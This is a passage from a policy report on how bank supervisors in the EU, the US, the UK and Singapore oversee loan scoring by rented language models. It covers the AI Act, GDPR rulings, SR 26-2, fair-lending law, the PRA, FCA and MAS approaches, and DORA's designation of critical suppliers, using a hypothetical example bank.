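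The ECB worried that banks would misunderstand this division, so it proposed two additions to the Act. A new paragraph in Article 2 would have confirmed that the Act doesn't affect the powers of the ECB and other bank supervisors. Another in Article 40 would have confirmed that harmonised standards are voluntary and don't limit the ECB's supervision. European standards bodies write these technical standards to help companies comply, and a system that follows them is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Without the second addition, a bank might cite a standard on risk management as proof that the ECB should be satisfied with its controls.

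Lawmakers put neither paragraph into the adopted Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They did add a paragraph 13 to Article 2, the number the ECB had suggested, but it lets the Commission relax some of the Act's requirements for products such as medical devices where product safety law protects people at least as well. The addition to Article 40 calls for standards that help makers of those products comply with both sets of rules. Neither change covers banking law. The ECB keeps its powers because they come from the EU treaties and banking regulations, but the Act still doesn't state clearly where the ECB's supervision ends and market surveillance begins.

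### When meeting banking rules counts as meeting the AI Act

Under some older clauses in the AI Act, a bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law also counts as complying with part of the Act. Lawmakers recognised that banks already have to run internal controls, monitor risks and keep records. The clauses cover banks as providers of high-risk systems and as deployers.

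| Duty under the AI Act | What the bank gains by following banking rules |
|---|---|
| Quality management system, as provider (Article 17) | Counts as fulfilled, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting |
| Monitoring the system in use, as deployer (Article 26) | Counts as fulfilled |
| Technical documentation and automatic logs (Articles 18, 19 and 26) | The bank must still keep them, but can do so within its banking records |
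| Risk management for the system (Article 9) | The bank must still do it, but can combine it with existing procedures |
| Data quality, human oversight and accuracy (Articles 10, 14 and 15) | No general exemption |

The relief mostly concerns how the bank organises itself. Its scoring tools must still be accurate and use good data. The ECB welcomed the principle, saying it spares banks double reporting and potentially conflicting views from their supervisors.

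But under the arrangement, compliance with one law depends on compliance with another, and different authorities check the two. Suppose that in 2028 BaFin, as the market surveillance authority, asks the example bank to show its quality management system, the procedures that keep the tool in line with the Act. The bank replies that it follows the banking rules on governance, so most of this duty counts as fulfilled. The ECB, which supervises the bank's governance, judges whether it follows those rules.

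The ECB may have concluded a year earlier that nobody at the bank was clearly accountable for the scoring tool. That finding would undermine the bank's reply, but the ECB says it lacks a clear legal basis for sharing it with BaFin in this role, so BaFin might have to investigate the same facts again. Some BaFin staff may already know about the finding, because national supervisors work with the ECB in the joint teams that supervise large banks, but confidentiality rules restrict what they can do with it.

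The harder case is when the ECB has found nothing wrong. Its inspectors look for threats to the bank's soundness. A bank could have clear responsibilities, regular reports to its board and a competent audit team, and still never check whether the tool marks down part-time workers without good reason. If its governance satisfies the banking rules, the bank benefits from the clause even though no inspector has checked for this either. The damage is limited because the Act's separate duties on data quality and accuracy still apply to the tool, and BaFin can enforce them from December 2027. But BaFin would have to start with the tool itself, without a quality management system that it can fully inspect for this purpose.

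The ECB also feared that banks would make the opposite mistake and conclude from the clauses that the ECB applies the AI Act. A bank that passed an ECB inspection might then believe it had also passed an AI Act check.

### One set of models, two judges

The ECB gives internal models as an example of conflict between AI and banking rules. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, but not the calculation of capital. Article 144 of the Capital Requirements Regulation links the two by requiring a bank that wants to use internal models for credit risk to give their ratings and estimates an essential role in approving credit.

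That rule prevents a bank from showing its supervisor one model that makes its borrowers look safe and its capital needs small, while using another for its real lending decisions. Supervisors have more confidence in estimates that the bank also uses when its own money is at stake. But the rule also means that the lending score and the capital estimate usually share data and borrower characteristics, and often a model. The prudential supervisor judges the capital estimate and the market surveillance authority judges the lending score, and the ECB warned that the two may give the bank conflicting guidance.

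Suppose the example bank has permission to use an internal model to calculate its capital requirements, and that both this model and its loan-scoring tool use hours worked as an input. In 2028 BaFin examines the scoring tool and concludes that it puts part-time workers at an unfair disadvantage. The bank removes hours worked from both, which changes the estimated default probabilities of thousands of borrowers. If the change is material, the bank needs the ECB's approval before using the new version of the internal model for capital. In 2029 the ECB reviews how well the new version separates borrowers who repay from those who don't.

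The two authorities would agree if part-time workers repaid as reliably as everyone else, because removing the penalty would then make the scores both fairer and more accurate. The authorities could disagree if part-time workers defaulted slightly more often. The ECB might then find that the new model misses a real risk, and ask the bank to restore the information or hold more capital. The bank couldn't easily avoid this conflict by lending with one model and calculating capital with the other, because the capital model has to play an essential part in lending.

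It would help if BaFin asked the ECB about the effect on capital before ordering a change. But the ECB acknowledged that even a proper exchange of information wouldn't completely remove the cause of the problem. Banking law and the AI Act set different requirements for linked models. The ECB also expected that the two authorities would usually assess each model at different times, so a bank could finish one round of changes just as the other authority began its review.

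A bank that scores applicants with a rented language model can still face this conflict even if it uses an older, approved internal model to calculate capital. If the language model gradually replaces the older model in lending decisions, the ECB can ask whether the bank still meets the condition for its permission. The bank would then have to show that the older model still affects those decisions, for example by requiring an acceptable result from both.

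The ECB proposed a way to reduce the overlap for the simplest models. It asked lawmakers to take credit scoring off the high-risk list where it relies only on linear or logistic regression under human supervision. A logistic regression multiplies each characteristic of the applicant, such as income or past arrears, by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Anyone with the weights can see why one applicant scored lower than another. The ECB argued that such models lack the opacity that the Act's strict rules are meant to address, and that prudential supervisors already examine them closely. (Its explanatory note also mentions decision trees, which the wording it proposed leaves out.)

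This argument is stronger on transparency than on fairness. An unfair weight is easier to find in a regression, but somebody still has to look for it, and prudential supervisors look mainly for mispriced risk. Lawmakers didn't adopt the proposal, and it would not have helped the example bank anyway, because the bank's scoring tool is a language model, not a regression.

### Do the rules contradict each other?

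Four months before the ECB's opinion, the EBA had reached a calmer conclusion. In November 2025 it published the results of a mapping exercise that compared the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as they apply to credit scoring, with the rules banks already follow. The AI Act requirements included risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. The banking rules included the capital rules, DORA, the EU's consumer and mortgage credit directives, and the EBA's own guidelines on lending and governance.

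The EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking and payments law, which it described as complementary. It saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise existing ones, though it expected banks to need some effort to fit the two frameworks together. For 2026 and 2027, it planned to promote cooperation between financial supervisors and market surveillance authorities, and to contribute to the Commission's work on applying the Act to banks. Machado said in February that the ECB was also contributing to that work, through a financial services group under the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act.

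The two findings are compatible because they address different questions. The EBA compared the written requirements, and a bank can satisfy two texts that both require good data and human oversight. The ECB was concerned with what happens when two authorities with different priorities apply those texts to the same model a year apart. Detecting that kind of conflict would take real cases rather than a comparison of texts, and there are none yet for credit scoring.

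Soon after the EU agreed the AI Act, Risk.net's *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks* reported fears among policy insiders of a turf war between the new AI regulators and financial supervisors. One policy-maker thought the European Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's supervision of model risk. This could happen if a bank buys its scoring tool from the company that made the underlying model, because the Commission's AI Office would examine the tool while the ECB examined how the bank controlled the risk of using it.

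Duplicated work is the more likely result. At a March 2026 seminar of the financial policy forum Eurofi, an official complained that overlapping EU digital rules, including the AI Act, DORA and data protection law, created administrative burdens (Eurofi, *Digital Omnibus Package*, 2026). A bank can comply with all the rules at once and still have to explain the same scoring tool several times to officials who each want different documents.

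### Data protection authorities as a third supervisor

Data protection authorities have had power over automated credit decisions for longer than any AI regulator. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the Omnibus left it in place alongside the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

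A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the bank automatically refuses everyone who scores below 60, Article 22 applies, and the woman who works three days a week could ask a member of staff to look at her case again.

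In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for banks to argue, as many would, that their scores only assist a human decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it withheld the details, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

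The Court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. It was concerned that if only the lender's final step counted, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the lender usually wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The ruling covers companies that score people for lenders. It probably doesn't make the maker of a general-purpose model responsible for each loan. That responsibility falls more naturally on the example bank, which writes the prompt, sets the threshold and runs applicants' data through the model for its own purposes. The Court's reasoning also weakens the argument that a loan officer's signature is enough to avoid Article 22. If staff approve almost everything the score recommends, an authority could conclude that the score determines the decision.

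In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the Court added that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the claimed secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The example bank could explain that the model receives payslips and account statements, and it could test how the score changes if the applicant's hours go up. It would be harder for the bank to explain reliably how the model weighed the payslips, and it can't hand over the maker's training records because it doesn't have them.

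The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 through national laws, overlaps with the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. It lets consumers ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review whenever a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. Each country chooses the authority that enforces the directive, so in some countries a conduct supervisor may handle a complaint that would otherwise go to the data protection authority.

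The Omnibus reduced some of the duplication between data protection law and the AI Act. Besides the Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights, the bank will usually have to write a data protection impact assessment. It may now cite or copy relevant sections of that document in the fundamental rights assessment.

The Omnibus also addressed a conflict between bias testing and the GDPR. To find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority or people with an illness, a bank may need to know who belongs to those groups, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. The new Article 4a allows it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be enough. The bank must restrict access to the data, share it with no one else, and delete it once the bias is corrected. Sex and working hours aren't among the GDPR's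 specially protected categories, so the bank doesn't need this exception to check how its tool treats women who work part-time.

A bank that included applicants' ethnicity or health in test requests to an outside company's model would probably break the ban on passing such data to others. It would have to send the applications without this information and compare the scores by group on its own systems. It would also have to delete the sensitive data afterwards, so a market surveillance authority that doubted the results two years later couldn't repeat the test on the same records.

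## Who supervises where there is no general AI regulator?

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore have nothing like the EU's AI Act, so a bank there that scores loans with a rented model deals mainly with the authorities that already supervise its lending. American bank regulators left generative AI out of the new guidance on models they issued in April 2026. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has principles broad enough to cover it, though they don't apply to every bank. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the whole financial sector, has proposed guidelines that expressly include generative AI.

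### What American examiners used to expect

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions when a model is wrong or misused. Bankers know the guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

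The main idea was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve explained in its cover letter as critical analysis by objective, well-informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. At the example bank, a tester whose bonus rose with the number of loans would have the wrong incentive, and one whose objections the lending department could ignore would have no influence.

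Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, notes that under the old guidance, banks had to review each model at least once a year. The board or its delegates had to approve the bank's model policies every year. For a vendor's model, the bank was supposed to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed it, validate the model independently and have a plan in case the vendor could no longer supply it.

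A bank that rents a large language model can do most of this, but it can't get much evidence about how the model was developed because makers rarely share it. The 2011 guidance therefore fitted such models badly. It still gave examiners useful questions to ask, and a bank that couldn't answer them had to justify using the model.

### The guidance that replaced it

The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's introductory letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance can also matter to smaller banks that use many complex models or go beyond ordinary community banking.

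| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review of models | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Role of the board | Approves policies on models every year, itself or through delegates | No specific duty, only clear roles and accountability |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and contingency plans | Validation, an understanding of the model and continued monitoring, with no explicit call for contingency plans |
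| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| If a bank departs from it | Formally non-binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote to its definition of a model. The agencies' reason was that these technologies are new and changing fast. Where the guidance doesn't apply, it says a bank's existing practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". Sullivan & Cromwell read this to mean that generative AI isn't exempt from supervision, and that banks must manage it under the general expectations that apply to everything they do.

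The footnote produces an odd result for loan scoring. If a large American bank scores applicants with decision trees, the guidance applies and calls for validation, monitoring and documentation. If the bank replaces the trees with a rented language model, which is much harder to inspect, the guidance no longer applies to the tool, even if the applicants, loans and decision threshold are the same. The agencies have a point that detailed advice on language models would date quickly, but much of the 2026 text isn't technical. Its advice to compare a model's predictions with what borrowers later did works for any model that predicts repayment.

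On the same day, the OCC withdrew other documents, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change. An OCC examiner who wanted to inspect the example bank's scoring tool in May 2026 therefore had no current OCC guidance written specifically for scoring models, and the general guidance on models excluded the tool.

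In the same bulletin, the OCC promised that the agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future", inviting comments on model risk and in particular on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which lists its notices up to 2 December, doesn't include one, so the agencies had apparently not issued it more than seven months later.

### What an examiner can still enforce

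An examiner can't criticise an American bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. But under a footnote in the guidance, supervisors may act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". Federal banking law has used the phrase "unsafe or unsound" for decades, and it is broad enough to cover the use of a generative model that nobody at the bank tested.

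Before a formal order, an examiner usually sends the bank's board and managers a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written demand to correct a weakness. In August 2026, the OCC adopted a final rule on when it may use these demands and what counts as unsafe or unsound. Its October 2025 joint proposal with the FDIC tied "unsafe or unsound" to actual or likely material harm to a bank's finances. The OCC's announcement, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, listed the new model guidance among earlier steps in the same programme, along with a return to "a risk-based approach rooted in law".

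A financial test is better at catching bad loans than wrongful refusals. If a new version of the rented model approved thousands of people who couldn't repay, the losses might be large enough for an examiner to act. A large bank would hardly notice the interest it lost by refusing thousands of people who could repay. An examiner who found those refusals early could discuss them with the bank but might struggle to demand a correction, unless they also broke a law.

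Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the agencies to scrap their recent policies that raise the bar for examiners to criticise banks. She said the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her concern applies particularly to cyberattacks, because examiners have to act on a weakness before it causes the bank a loss.

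Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use existing tools to make sure these systems operate safely. His argument and Warren's are partly about different things, since an examiner can have good methods for finding a weakness and still lack the power to make the bank fix it.

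### The OCC's framework and the examiners' questions

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", in line with an executive order issued that autumn. It uses the term for all the systems that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including a chatbot that drafts emails, whereas elsewhere the term usually means AI far more capable than people.

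The framework has sixteen components, including data, vendors, testing and human oversight. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments by itself may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, the example bank's loan-scoring tool deserves more attention than its chatbot if the chatbot only explains products, but perhaps not if the chatbot can also buy investments for customers.

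Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) is a law firm's summary of what examiners might look for. Before a launch and after a material change, a bank may document what the system is for, what data it can reach and when a person must review its output. The scope and frequency of checks may depend on how much the bank relies on models that a third party supplies or continuously updates. These points suit a rented model better than the 2011 guidance. An examiner could use them to ask the example bank what it did when the maker released a new version and the scores fell by three points.

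But the framework places no duties on banks. Newsroom America reported in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it and didn't intend it to set enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster still thought it gives banks a useful picture of what examiners may consider, and many banks will probably prepare for that. The framework also guides only the OCC's own examiners, so it doesn't cover banks under the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

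Examiners were asking about AI before they had the framework. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had added detailed questions to routine examinations. They asked whether AI systems could reach or infer data beyond their permissions, whether banks could shut the systems down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own security and governance standards. According to the report, the agencies only wanted to understand how banks use AI. By October, Anand and colleagues reported, regulators were asking whether banks used AI agents to defend themselves against cyberattacks, in addition to the questions about Chinese technology and autonomous systems.

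These reported questions were mostly about security and control, and none concerned whether a model scores borrowers accurately or fairly. That may reflect the year's AI incidents or, since examinations are confidential, what sources chose to tell reporters.

Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported a July speech in which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she wanted a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk AI. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argued that every part of a bank, including procurement, legal and audit, now has to update its assumptions for machines that act without being asked. It also asked whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes.

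In September, the state supervisors' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for state examiners to use when inspecting banks' AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, but the very largest banks mostly have national charters. A state-chartered bank that also has a federal supervisor could therefore get detailed questions about its language model from a state examiner and looser ones from a federal examiner.

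### What fair-lending law requires of the model

American fair-lending law applies to a lender whatever technology it uses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age, marital status and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars lenders from discounting income because it comes from part-time work, though they may consider how large the income is and how likely it is to continue. If the rented model marked down the customer who works three days a week just for working part-time, the bank would probably have broken this rule, even if the fault began in the model's training.

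Regulation B also gives refused applicants a right to the specific main reasons for the decision, and the reasons must describe what the lender actually considered. This is difficult with a language model, because its explanation of a score may be fluent but not match what produced the score. A safer method is to change one fact at a time, such as the applicant's hours or arrears, and see which changes would have led to approval. Even this may give unstable results if the model sometimes scores the same application differently.

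A more technical rule concerns how a lender developed its scoring system. A lender may use age as a predictive factor only in a system that meets four conditions:

- it rests on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period
- its purpose is to evaluate applicants' creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business
- its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods
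- the lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when necessary

A credit scorecard can satisfy these conditions, but a general-purpose model, trained on huge amounts of text for many purposes, probably doesn't. The bank would then have to keep age from influencing the score in ways the rule forbids. Leaving out the date of birth might not be enough, because account statements show pension payments and student discounts, which can hint at a customer's age.

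Supervisors have become less willing to look for unintended discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. That July, the OCC told its examiners to stop checking banks for disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the conduct supervisor for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, proposed to remove the doctrine from Regulation B.

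Language models make this change more important. A model rarely has an explicit instruction to treat women or black applicants worse, so the most practical way to find a problem is to compare outcomes statistically. The part-time rule and the duty to give reasons don't depend on disparate impact, but they help mainly once someone has complained, and an applicant who gets a plausible explanation may never suspect that the model treated her group differently.

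### State laws and federal pre-emption

States can act where federal agencies don't. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that the company's automated underwriting used the default rate at an applicant's college, which put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company hadn't tested its model for such effects. She relied on fair-lending and consumer protection law and needed no AI statute. Earnest isn't a bank and the case didn't involve a general-purpose model, but the same legal theory would apply to a bank that rents one.

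Some states have AI statutes too. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, required companies to protect people from discrimination by systems that make important decisions, including lending decisions. It exempted banks whose supervisors examined them under published guidance on such systems that was substantially equivalent to the Act. SR 26-2 would have been a weak basis for that exemption, since it excludes generative AI and sets no enforceable standards. Colorado's legislature postponed the Act in 2025, before any bank had to test the exemption.

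Two kinds of pre-emption limit what states can do. The older kind protects national banks. Under the National Bank Act, a state consumer finance law doesn't apply to a national bank if it prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of the bank's powers. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court told lower courts to decide this by comparing the state law with the laws in its earlier cases, so a bank can't assume it is exempt. A state law requiring every lender to test its scoring model for bias would be a new case, and lawyers could argue it either way.

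National banks also have some protection from state inspectors because, with limited exceptions, only the OCC may examine their books and operations. The Supreme Court ruled in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) that a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law, but can't demand its records as a supervisor would. An attorney general who suspected that the example bank's loan scores broke state law would need enough evidence to sue before obtaining the bank's tests.

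The OCC pre-empted state laws on subjects other than AI in 2026. Its bulletins include an order against an Illinois law on card fees and a determination on state laws about interest on escrow accounts, where lenders hold borrowers' money for taxes and insurance. No bulletin title listed up to 2 December refers to pre-empting a state AI law.

The newer kind of pre-emption would shield AI itself from state laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Congress left a similar measure out of that year's defence bill. In December 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order works only if judges agree with the department or Congress passes a law.

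In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to add rules. The federal banking agencies had moved in the opposite direction by putting agentic AI outside their guidance.

Some American authorities look at general-purpose models, but for other dangers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested advanced models under voluntary agreements with their makers, mainly for national security risks. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires the largest makers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates an office for large model makers inside the Department of Financial Services. That department also supervises state-chartered banks and insurers, so it will have both staff who know lending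 and staff who deal with model makers. But the Act concerns severe harms such as mass casualties, and the office is not responsible for checking whether a model judges borrowers well.

The agencies are also revising what they expect of banks that use outside suppliers. They announced a draft in September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and extended the comment period in November.

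### Old rules and broad principles in Britain

Supervisors abroad have moved away from the American approach. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July consultancy note, described international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. In Britain, the PRA's model risk principles, which took effect in May 2024, borrow heavily from the 2011 American guidance. But the American definition of a model covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates, while the PRA's also covers qualitative output, such as text. A language model can therefore be a model under the British principles whether it writes answers for customers or produces a loan score.

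Under the PRA's five principles, a bank should identify its models and classify them by risk, govern them properly, develop and use them carefully, validate them independently, and have ways to limit the damage when a model performs badly. It should also make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. For a vendor's model, the PRA expects the bank to confirm that the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standards, and to check the model's performance against the bank's own results.

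The example bank can realistically meet the second expectation for a rented language model, because it has records of who repaid. The first is much harder to meet, because the maker may have tested the model on programming, mathematics and general knowledge but not on British loan applicants. In practice, the bank has to make up for this by testing its own use more thoroughly, limiting what the model decides or choosing a simpler model.

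The principles apply only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. A smaller bank without that permission could rent the same language model for the same purpose and the principles wouldn't cover it, though the PRA's general rules on governance, risk control and outsourcing still would. As in the United States, the principles are expectations, not binding rules. But the PRA hasn't promised not to criticise banks that depart from them, so a British supervisor can raise a departure with a bank when an American one might not be able to.

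The FCA, Britain's conduct supervisor, has decided not to write special rules for AI because it thinks the technology changes too quickly and existing rules already cover the results. The most important of these is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. If the example bank's chatbot steers cautious savers into risky funds, the FCA can ask why the bank didn't notice, without needing to establish why the model did it.

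An advantage of that approach is that the duty stays the same when the bank changes its model, but firms have to work out for themselves how much testing is enough. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the FCA can hold a named manager to account for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Reasonable steps are hard to identify when the model's maker can change the model and nobody at the bank can fully explain it.

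In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial authorities, argued in a report that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened. The committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what the FCA expects of senior managers. It also called for stress tests for an AI-driven market shock and asked the Treasury to use its powers over critical suppliers.

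The FCA answered that it had already done extensive work to help firms use AI safely and would consider the report carefully. The Bank pointed to its existing work, including its published assessment of the risks AI poses to financial stability. A week after the report, the FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, to lead a review of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services. In April the Bank and the PRA set out their plans for responsible AI adoption.

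The committee and the FCA disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Much of what the committee wanted was an explanation of existing rules, and it didn't call for a British AI Act. The FCA's argument that detailed rules would soon be outdated is weaker against guidance, which it can revise at any time. But if the FCA's guidance listed the tests it considered sufficient for a chatbot, firms might run those tests and stop looking for problems those tests don't cover.

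When scoring loan applicants, the bank must also obey data protection law, which the Information Commissioner enforces, and the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination. Giving part-time workers lower scores, for example, could indirectly discriminate against women. The government's AI Security Institute comes closest of any authority to examining the model itself. It tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but it isn't a regulator, it depends largely on makers' cooperation, and it doesn't check whether a model is suitable for scoring British borrowers.

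### One supervisor for the whole sector in Singapore

Singapore has a simpler arrangement because the MAS, its central bank, supervises banks, insurers and investment firms for both soundness and conduct. A single authority can therefore ask whether the example bank's loan scores predict defaults, whether they treat customers fairly and whether the chatbot gives suitable advice. In the euro area, these questions could involve the ECB, a national market surveillance authority and a conduct supervisor.

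The MAS first published principles in 2018, covering fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI and data analysis. In 2024, it reviewed how selected banks managed AI, and it published good practices that December. Some banks tested suppliers' models more thoroughly to make up for what the suppliers didn't disclose, prepared for a supplier to withdraw its support, and updated contracts. Banks are vulnerable on these points when they use a supplier's model, and American guidance now covers them in less detail than it did in 2011.

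In November 2025, the MAS went further and proposed guidelines for all financial institutions on managing the risks of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. It took comments until the end of January 2026 and proposed to give firms twelve months to adapt once it issued the final version. The proposal has three main parts, though the final text may differ.

The first would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk and making sure that the firm's existing risk framework covers it. The second would have firms find out where they use AI, keep an up-to-date inventory and judge how much each use matters, based on the impact of a failure, the complexity of the AI and the firm's reliance on it. The third covers controls over the life of an AI system, such as data quality, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing, monitoring and the management of changes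 and outside suppliers.

At the example bank, the loan scores would rank high on impact, because a wrong score can lead the bank to deny someone a loan, and on complexity, because they come from a language model. Reliance would depend on how staff use the scores. If loan officers approve whatever the model recommends, the bank relies on it heavily, even if its policy describes the score as advice. The chatbot might rank lower if it explains products and higher if it recommends them. The proposal applies to all three of the bank's uses, whereas the EU's high-risk rules cover only the loan scores.

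MAS guidelines aren't law, and departing from them isn't an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. The guidelines therefore have more force than SR 26-2, because the American agencies have ruled out criticism for non-compliance with SR 26-2 alone.

A single authority such as the MAS could more easily settle the kind of conflict that working hours might cause between BaFin and the ECB, because it would weigh fairness and accuracy together before telling the bank what to do. It would still have to choose between the two aims. It might give soundness more weight than a separate conduct supervisor would, and outsiders might never learn that it had made a choice.

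The MAS guidelines would apply to the whole financial sector but not to the company that trained the model, which is usually in another country. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which is responsible for the digital industry, has published governance frameworks for generative AI and supports testing tools, but companies use them voluntarily. If the model marks down part-time workers at three Singapore banks, the MAS could tell all three to correct their scores or stop using the model, but the banks would have to persuade its maker to change the model itself.

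## Can bank supervisors examine the company that makes the model?

A supervisor who wants to know why the example bank's loan scores fell by three points will normally ask the bank. Some laws also let financial authorities question the bank's suppliers directly. Under the EU's DORA and Britain's regime for critical third parties, an authority must first designate the supplier on the grounds that many financial firms depend on it. The US Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the banking agencies examine certain work that any outside company does for a bank, without a designation.

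None of these laws excludes model makers. The EU's first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, and Britain's two rounds of designations in 2026 include the large cloud companies that run models for banks, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI, whose main business is making models.

### How the EU chooses critical suppliers

DORA's process starts with the register that every financial firm in the EU keeps of its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). The firm marks the contracts that support a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage its finances, services or legal compliance. The example bank's loan scoring would probably qualify. Supervisors pass the registers to the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs): the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets.

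DORA defines ICT services broadly, as digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. This definition easily covers access to a model through an API, where the bank's software sends requests to the maker's servers. It fits less well when a bank downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines, because the maker may provide nothing further.

According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA*, a law firm's summary, the ESAs judge suppliers by four criteria:

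- the effect on the financial system if the supplier suffered a large-scale failure
- the importance of the financial firms that rely on it
- how heavily banks, insurers and securities firms each depend on it
- how easily its customers could replace it

How easily a bank could replace a model maker depends on whether the ESAs count only the work of connecting the bank's software to a rival's model or also the work of making the scores reliable again. The example bank wrote its prompt and set its threshold of 60 for one particular model, so it would have to test a rival's model on past loans and probably choose a new threshold before it could lend safely. A model maker could argue that it is easy to replace because the connection itself takes only an afternoon.

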